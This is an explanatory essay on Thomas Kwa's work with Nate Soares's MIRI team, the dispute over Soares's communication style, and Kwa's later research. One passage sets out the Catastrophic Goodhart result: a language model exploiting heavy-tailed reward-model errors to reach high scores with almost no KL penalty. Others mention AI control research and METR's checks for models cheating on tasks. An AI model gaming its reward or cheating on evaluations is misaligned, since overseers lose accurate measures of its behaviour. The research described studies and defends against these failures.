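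Soares did not warn the others. They had joined his conversations so gradually that he was never prompted to do it at any single moment. He had also talked with Kwa about technical subjects in March 2022 and assumed Kwa already knew his style. Above all, he expected Hebbar to tell the people he hired what working with Soares could be like, but he neither asked Hebbar to do so nor checked that he had. Soares called this silly in retrospect and agreed it would have been better to warn them directly.

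In November 2022, Kwa heard from a friend of Soares that Soares was preparing a handbook, and Soares let the friend share a partial version. Barnett became fully aware of the problem only in December, at the team's first in-person meetings. He remembered some difficulty before then but thought he might have put it down to talking remotely. According to Barnett, the team received the handbook after those meetings. One team member first said that Soares had sent it, but later clarified that someone who knew Soares had sent it after the team asked for advice on communicating with him. Soares finished the draft around 22 February 2023 and believed he had shared the fuller version with the team by about then.

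The handbook names twelve ways conversations with Soares can go wrong, including frustration, lashing out, condescension, dismissal and tunnel vision. It also offers other ways of talking that people can request. Several readers praised it as an unusual effort. One of them thought it would work better as a shorter document that described actual good and bad conversations and reported how many people had found talking to Soares life-changing and how many wanted to avoid him.

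Soares lost confidence in the handbook. Nobody, on the team or elsewhere, ever asked for one of the alternatives it offered. Changing the way of talking did seem to help when he noticed his own frustration and suggested the change. A friend's suggestion that he lie on the floor worked better, and he sometimes offered to do so in a funny hat. He concluded that making sure people had the handbook mattered less than he had thought.

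The team's failure to use the handbook is only weak evidence against warnings in general. To use it, a junior researcher had to interrupt a senior one during a tense conversation and ask him to behave differently. Kwa said he was already too afraid to raise his disagreements about alignment, so he was unlikely to do this. Soares's own suggestions worked better, perhaps partly because they did not require the less powerful person to speak up.

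Soares also doubted that a warning would change many decisions. For example, if two people at a whiteboard asked him to comment on a technical question, and he first warned them that he might show frustration or despair, he did not expect them to say no. He had treated warnings as one of several things to try, but he thought Turner saw them as an obligation whether or not they improved the conversation. He was willing to experiment with them further, but would not promise to keep giving them reliably if they seemed useless.

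Barnett's evidence partly supports both sides. He doubted that a warning would have changed anyone's decision to join, and thought it was hard to understand how bad the meetings could feel before attending them. But he believed an earlier warning would have helped the team prepare and avoid some of the difficulty. Gillen's case comes closest to testing this, because his teammates had prepared him and he had a good experience. However, he also arrived shortly before the mentoring improved and was unusually comfortable with Soares's manner, so the warning may have contributed little.

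### Consent, open criticism and the duty of an employer

Turner argued mainly for informed choice. He said he would have been less outraged if people had suffered only in ways they expected. With an adequate warning, people who did not mind Soares's style, such as Hebbar and Gillen, could learn from him, and those likely to find it very painful could stay away. Turner believed that some people, including himself, would stay away. He had spoken publicly because he had seen friends and colleagues harmed in ways they had not expected.

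One commenter agreed that people should know what they are getting into but feared that social rules against hurting feelings could let people suppress views they disliked by taking offence, even sincerely. The commenter preferred to develop a thick skin, and also thought Turner was applying his principle to only one side. If blunt people must warn others that they may cause hurt, the commenter argued, people who object to bluntness should have to warn that they may silence someone.

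The danger is real in a field where most proposals probably fail and researchers need to hear why. But on Kwa's account, Soares criticised freely, and his reactions discouraged junior teammates from criticising. With an advance warning, he could still have said anything he wanted about the research, and his teammates might have been more willing to disagree with him.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher with long experience managing other researchers, put the duty on MIRI. He wrote that he knew very little about its internal workings, but that the conduct people had described was far outside any norms he would endorse. One of his reasons was psychological safety, which means people can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without fearing the consequences. Leaders whose staff are afraid to disagree with them are much less likely to get useful feedback. Kwa's silence about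 his disagreements is an example of this. Barnett wrote that he thought Steinhardt was largely right.

Steinhardt wanted Soares, not his colleagues, to bear the consequences of harsh conduct. For example, if Soares yelled at an operations staff member, that person would stop working for him until he apologised and credibly committed to being more courteous. Another commenter asked whether anyone had actually accused Soares of yelling. Steinhardt had seen similar behaviour change in other people once it had clear consequences for them, and he expected the same here. Soares had written elsewhere in the thread that he saw significant room for improvement and had worked on it with some success.

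Steinhardt's remedy requires someone with authority over the person concerned, and MIRI could not easily provide one for much of the project. Soares was still its executive director when he took on Hebbar, and he also sat on its board. MIRI had begun trying out his successor in February 2023, eight months before the public argument, so his later move to president was not a response to the thread.

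### What MIRI changed

MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, posting as lisathiergart, announced a set of measures in the thread before the end of 2023. She wrote that she had joined that summer partly because MIRI believed it could do better on this. Turner, one of the main critics, had mentored her at MATS, according to MIRI's staff page, *Lisa Thiergart*.

Soares was not directly managing any staff at the time. Thiergart would manage new research staff by default, and they would not need to interact with Soares. If Soares wanted to manage researchers again, candidates would read reports of other people's experiences, including those in the thread, talk to staff who had worked with him, and see the handbook before choosing whether to work with him. MIRI was also considering having a therapist moderate a conversation between Soares and each new colleague about communication. Thiergart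 was unsure how well this would work and proposed to test it.

New staff who did work with Soares could begin with a trial period. If problems arose, MIRI could offer a change of manager, a separate contact for personnel matters, a severance agreement or sessions with a licensed therapist. MIRI would also draft a communications policy for everyone, including Soares. Thiergart expected it to be vague but hoped a written clause would make staff less hesitant to raise problems. She wrote that Soares's exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour, and that he cared deeply about his colleagues. Turner had mainly demanded informed choice. These measures largely provided it, and KurtB welcomed them.

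The measures also went beyond a warning by giving junior staff someone other than Soares to turn to, which Kwa's team had lacked. But the consent process would begin only when Soares wanted to manage someone, and he had never thought of himself as managing most of Kwa's team. A similar group could have come to work under him just as gradually without triggering the process. The trial period covered anyone new who worked with him, so it would have protected such a group better.

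The arrangement depended heavily on Thiergart, whose job soon changed. She founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024, and MIRI now lists her as the team's former research lead. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, she spent two years at MIRI before moving to the Institute for Security and Technology. Someone else would have had to take over her part for the measures to continue as she described them.

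In a later comment, written after she had left her post as research manager, Thiergart said that people had a long history of difficult, unpleasant or harmful experiences with Soares. She thought this was important for anyone considering working with him or taking his advice on communication. Her evidence was second-hand and came mostly from her time as research manager, a job that put her in a good position to hear about such cases. All the cases she had heard about were professional. She did not say which came before the 2023 measures and which after, so readers can't tell from her comment whether the measures worked.

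Soares has since written about tone in a different setting, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), where he urges people to state their concerns about AI plainly, as if they were obvious and sensible. He says he is recommending courage about content, not rudeness, and acknowledges that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. A commenter objected that treating a claim as obvious when the listener disputes it makes it harder for the listener to ask why. This resembled Kwa's complaint about how Soares explained alignment. Soares agreed that it is usually helpful and kind to consider what the other person already believes, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend that something was obvious to them when it wasn't.

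## Theory or measurement first: the argument and what the team did next

After the project, Kwa doubted that this kind of research deserved much investment, even if someone taught it well. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, he said it was reasonable to expect people to get much better at early deconfusion, but he did not think a lack of it was holding alignment back. He thought agent foundations was progressing too slowly, and he guessed that alignment could succeed even if theory in that field did not get ahead of what people know about machine learning.

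Kwa thought deconfusion might matter more in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Even there, he suspected researchers needed more data before more insight. Machine learning advances by experiment, and neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would do far more for their field than a theoretical breakthrough. Interpretability researchers can already measure every neuron in an artificial network, and Kwa thought they lacked only the software to use those measurements.

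Kwa's main historical example came from a talk by the researcher David Bau. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out how life works from first principles. John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine in a simulated world of simple cells and reasoned that heredity must be digital so that errors could be corrected, but he got no further. Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson then used X-ray images of crystals to discover the structure of DNA, which explained far more. Kwa pointed out that theory never brought anyone close to designing a bacterium whose descendants could live only on cellulose. He concluded that it probably wouldn't let anyone design an AI that would only ever want to make diamonds.

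A commenter called aysja, who had studied neuroscience as an undergraduate and graduate student, drew the opposite lesson from that field. Neuroscientists have collected ever finer data for a hundred years, and many of them agree that they still understand very little. Aysja argued that researchers need theory to know which facts to collect. For example, aysja had once tried to find out how far the human cortex runs the same algorithm everywhere. Almost none of the huge literature on the cortex's structure helped, because nobody knew how differences in structure relate to differences in what the tissue computes.

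Aysja also thought Kwa had left out an important part of the DNA story. In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that the hereditary molecule had to be stable, like a crystal, but could not repeat one pattern throughout, because then it could not store varied information. Many biologists at the time expected the molecule to be a protein. Crick and Watson credited Schrödinger with ideas that guided their search, and aysja suspected that it went much faster as a result. Another reader objected that DNA in living cells isn't a crystal, so the argument from stability was wrong. The criticism is fair, but researchers can still get useful guidance from a partly mistaken idea. The episode doesn't favour either side much, since Schrödinger's argument could not have revealed the double helix without the X-ray images.

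Kwa changed his mind about a different example, his claim that physicists would easily have discovered relativity if they had seen clocks drift on GPS satellites or light bend around distant galaxies. Aysja replied that new concepts are hard to find even when the evidence is easy to see. Darwin took more than a year to get from the idea that breeders select animals to the idea that nature does. Kwa had assumed that the hard part of special relativity was finding the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate measurements made by observers in relative motion. But Hendrik Lorentz had those by 1904, and Einstein still had to develop the theory in 1905. Kwa also admitted that he had missed how theory guides experiment, since nobody would have built gravitational-wave detectors without relativity.

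Kwa came to see the question as one of timing. Researchers can work on deconfusion, experiments or better ways of collecting data, and each has diminishing returns. He thought a lack of theory had held back physics and biology early on, but that both are now fairly mature and limited mainly by experiment and engineering, though theory still plays a part. He called AI's situation weird and wasn't sure what to make of it. This is a sensible way to frame the disagreement, but it doesn't settle what the team should have done, because someone who thinks alignment is at the stage biology had reached in 1940 will still want more theoretical work like Schrödinger's.

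### When to give up on a hard problem

Raemon worried that people who find alignment theory hopeless might move to machine-learning research that mostly makes AI more capable, because progress is easier there. Kwa agreed that alignment researchers have less freedom than others to change topics, but he thought it reasonable to give up on one angle and try another, because sometimes a problem is too hard or nobody yet knows which simplifying assumptions are safe. He gave the example of an AI that reasons about its own reasoning. It might rewrite its concepts or invent a moral philosophy that changes its priorities, and he saw too many such possibilities to rule them all out by theory. Experiments might one day show which ones matter.

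He also suggested that people whose research also advances AI capabilities may think alignment is easier than others do. Suppose a line of research produces one unit of alignment progress for every two units of capability, and dangerous AI arrives at ten units of capability. The research will have produced five units of alignment by that point. If alignment needs only four, the research is a good bet, but if it needs eight, the research has used up time that slower, safer work might have needed. On this view, two people can agree about what a project will produce and still disagree about whether anyone should do it.

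Gillen wanted to keep working on the problems that Kwa wanted to leave. He thought the most confused ones were the most valuable for him to work on, mainly because so few other people worked on them. His central example was finding a formal account of abstraction, roughly how a mind groups details into useful concepts. He was wary of getting stuck forever, so he planned to practise on similar but easier problems. In one type, he would have to give an agent in a small simulated world a goal that is hard to observe, without building the right concepts into the agent beforehand. Others involved simple kinds of self-reference, or proofs that an algorithm for optimisation or inference is sound. His teammates disagreed about how relevant some of these were.

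When Raemon asked Gillen how he would know when to stop, Gillen said he mostly judged by whether he was still excited about the research after arguing with people who disagreed, or imagining their objections. Soares had recently given the team similar advice, to pursue whatever source of hope felt most real. Excitement is a weak test on its own, because a researcher who has spent months on an idea has reasons to stay excited about it. The practice problems would provide a better test, because if Gillen repeatedly failed at easier problems of the same type, he would have a reason to give up on the hard ones regardless of how he felt about them.

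Barnett's choice depended on whether MIRI was right. If it was, he thought these confused problems might be almost the only technical work that would help; otherwise, they were worth much less. He was also considering that MIRI might be right but the technical work too hard, in which case he should turn to communication and politics. He was more hopeful than Soares about persuading other alignment researchers. Hebbar was still working on the direction he had found in June.

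MIRI was changing too. As far as Kwa knew in September 2023, it was not hiring anyone to continue the team's type of theory, and Thiergart's governance team came a few months later. Gillen and Barnett were therefore still interested in conceptual work after much of the institutional support for it had ended.

### A research journal and a theorem

Kwa wanted projects with better feedback. He was most excited about interpretability and about control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they turn out to be misaligned. He looked for collaborators who had a doctorate or had published two papers at leading conferences, more research experience than most of his MIRI teammates had. He hoped to start with clean, tractable computer science and work up to mildly confusing concepts.

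In November 2023 Kwa began publishing *Thomas Kwa’s research journal* because he thought that junior AI safety researchers still got poor feedback and were probably repeating each other's mistakes. In one project, he and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tried to make KataGo, a program that plays Go, choose the worst possible move instead of the best, in order to understand how it plans. At first, switching off a few parts of the network seemed to work. Then Kwa looked at the moves and found that the program was just playing in one of two corners. The work had taken about 14 days, and he wished he had checked the moves sooner.

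In another project, Kwa tested a method for finding the part of a network that performs a given task. The known answer had 11 connections, but his method found a version that worked almost perfectly with only two. He spent much of a week looking for a bug before discovering that the smaller answer was correct. One component gave the same output for every valid input, so removing it did not change the test result.

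Kwa still wasted work when he ran experiments, but he could find these mistakes himself, in days or weeks, by looking at a Go board or tracing a small network. At MIRI he had often needed Soares to tell him that something was wrong. He still sought criticism. On 28 November he and Shlegeris discussed ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model, and Kwa came away thinking that he should perhaps aim for that directly instead of hoping that interpretability would lead to it.

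The journal also shows that Kwa still had ties to the old team and to theory. He was helping Barnett and Gillen finish some work from MIRI, which, according to an earlier version of the journal, included an argument that training is very likely to produce misaligned AI systems. He applied to MATS that month, and both Garriga-Alonso and Turner accepted him. Around the same time, he complained in another LessWrong discussion that people were debating how to run mentorship programmes in agent foundations without looking at the technical problems. He thought any effort to bring in new researchers had to depend on which problems were important and tractable, and he suggested a few, such as how an agent can have a goal of limited scope.

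Kwa's best-developed theoretical work concerned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. According to his list of LessWrong posts, he published the first results in May 2023, while he was still at MIRI part time. The later work applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. A second model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

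Those scores always contain errors. A response's score U is its true value V plus an error X. To stop the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually penalise it for departing too far from its original behaviour. They quantify the departure with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Training then aims to maximise the average U minus a multiple of the KL divergence.

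Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so the original model produces a response with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million times. If the new model does so once in 1,000 times, its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. With errors above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of only about 0.00015. The model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. It still behaves like the original model nearly all the time, so if true value is light-tailed, its responses are on average hardly any better.

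With light tails, the chance of an extreme error falls too fast for this to work. If the chance of an error above t were e<sup>−t</sup>, the first change in the example would require a divergence of about 10, roughly a thousand times as much. The paper proves that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the true value as high as one likes.

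The team then tested two reward models by examining their scores for tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though those for one set of random texts were ambiguous. If the model used the best text from the search one time in 100, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13.

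The result is limited because error and true value are probably not independent in practice, and because the theorem shows that bad solutions exist, not that training will find them. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a less formal May 2024 post on the work, Kwa and his collaborators suggest setting upper and lower limits on the reward or using a different penalty. A reader pointed out that such huge scores should be easy to notice during training. Kwa thought this was fair and changed his claim to say the problem would be difficult, rather than impossible, to spot.

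Kwa and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in December 2024. They started from a vague worry that optimising for an imperfect goal will go badly, and found conditions under which it does or doesn't. This is close to what the MIRI team had hoped to learn from Soares, except that Kwa could prove the result and then check on real models whether its main condition held.

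### Measuring AI by human working time

Kwa's next job was at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do. He was a main author on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which first appeared in March 2025. The current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), compares models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model would complete half the time.

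The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person between a second and many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) to each model's results. In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50 per cent.

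For example, if the fit gives a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, with natural logarithms, the odds of success are 60 divided by the task's length in minutes. A 15-minute task has odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance of success. A 60-minute task has even odds, and a four-hour task has a 20 per cent chance. The model's 50 per cent horizon is therefore 60 minutes, and its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. In the study, models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

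The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In the paper's simple extrapolation, the horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate. If this rate continues, models will reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the original extrapolation.

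This is much clearer feedback than Kwa had at MIRI. He helped make a numerical prediction, and within two years new models had shown it was too cautious. Each measurement is also fairly quick. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model, including checks for cheating.

A metric can give clear feedback and still measure the wrong thing. The main criticism of the time horizon is that it doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

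Kwa had already conceded much of this when he answered earlier critics, about nine months after the paper came out. He wrote that people often misread the horizon as the time an AI can work alone. He also warned that a model with a given horizon can't necessarily take over all shorter tasks, because some jobs need a success rate of 98 per cent or more. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's tasks were also tidier than real work and needed less background knowledge. In the original paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If the companies' figures count the time of staff who already know the project, that difference could explain much of the gap Naam found.

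Kwa defended the long-run trend and cared less about any one model's score. Naam's evidence is more troubling for that trend, because OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The 2025 paper had found similar trends on tidier and messier tasks, but all of those were test tasks with automatic scoring.

Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis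 as models mastered most of its tasks. It had just corrected a mistake, and the correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent.

The November update added harder and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article explains that training works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Kwa's MIRI team had struggled with that kind of work for a similar reason.

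### From METR to OpenAI

Kwa left METR in 2026 after about 1.7 years and is now on OpenAI's technical staff. He joined OpenAI to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, which he thought he could do better with the company's data. Several LessWrong readers raised a version of Raemon's old worry, that understanding this process better would mainly help OpenAI speed it up. Kwa took the risk seriously but replied that governments would struggle to regulate something nobody understood. He said he would probably leave or change teams if he couldn't publish anything meaningful within four to six months.

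One reader asked Kwa why working there would be less likely to distort his judgement than other people's. One reason he gave was that he had left a MIRI project partly because he disagreed with Soares. In 2023 he had said that he went part time because there were too few concrete problems, and that he was too afraid to raise all his disagreements. Both explanations could be true, since he could have doubted Soares's approach without saying so. But the 2023 explanation is probably the better guide to why he left, because he gave it in the month the project ended and gave the later one while defending his independence.

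Kwa's career is only weak evidence that he was right to choose measurement. He had already gone part time and published his first Goodhart results before the MIRI project ended, so he was choosing work that suited him. Gillen preferred conceptual problems and might have done badly at METR. The dialogue does not include Larsen's or Lucassen's account of how the year affected their choices.

Kwa also had far more support later than at MIRI, where his team was small and mostly inexperienced. The time-horizon paper has 26 authors, and METR collected more than 2,500 hours of human attempts at the tasks. Kwa noted in 2023 that good experimental work on alignment had recently grown very quickly, which gave newcomers more methods to copy and more people to ask. A junior researcher who left theory in 2018 would have found far fewer of both.
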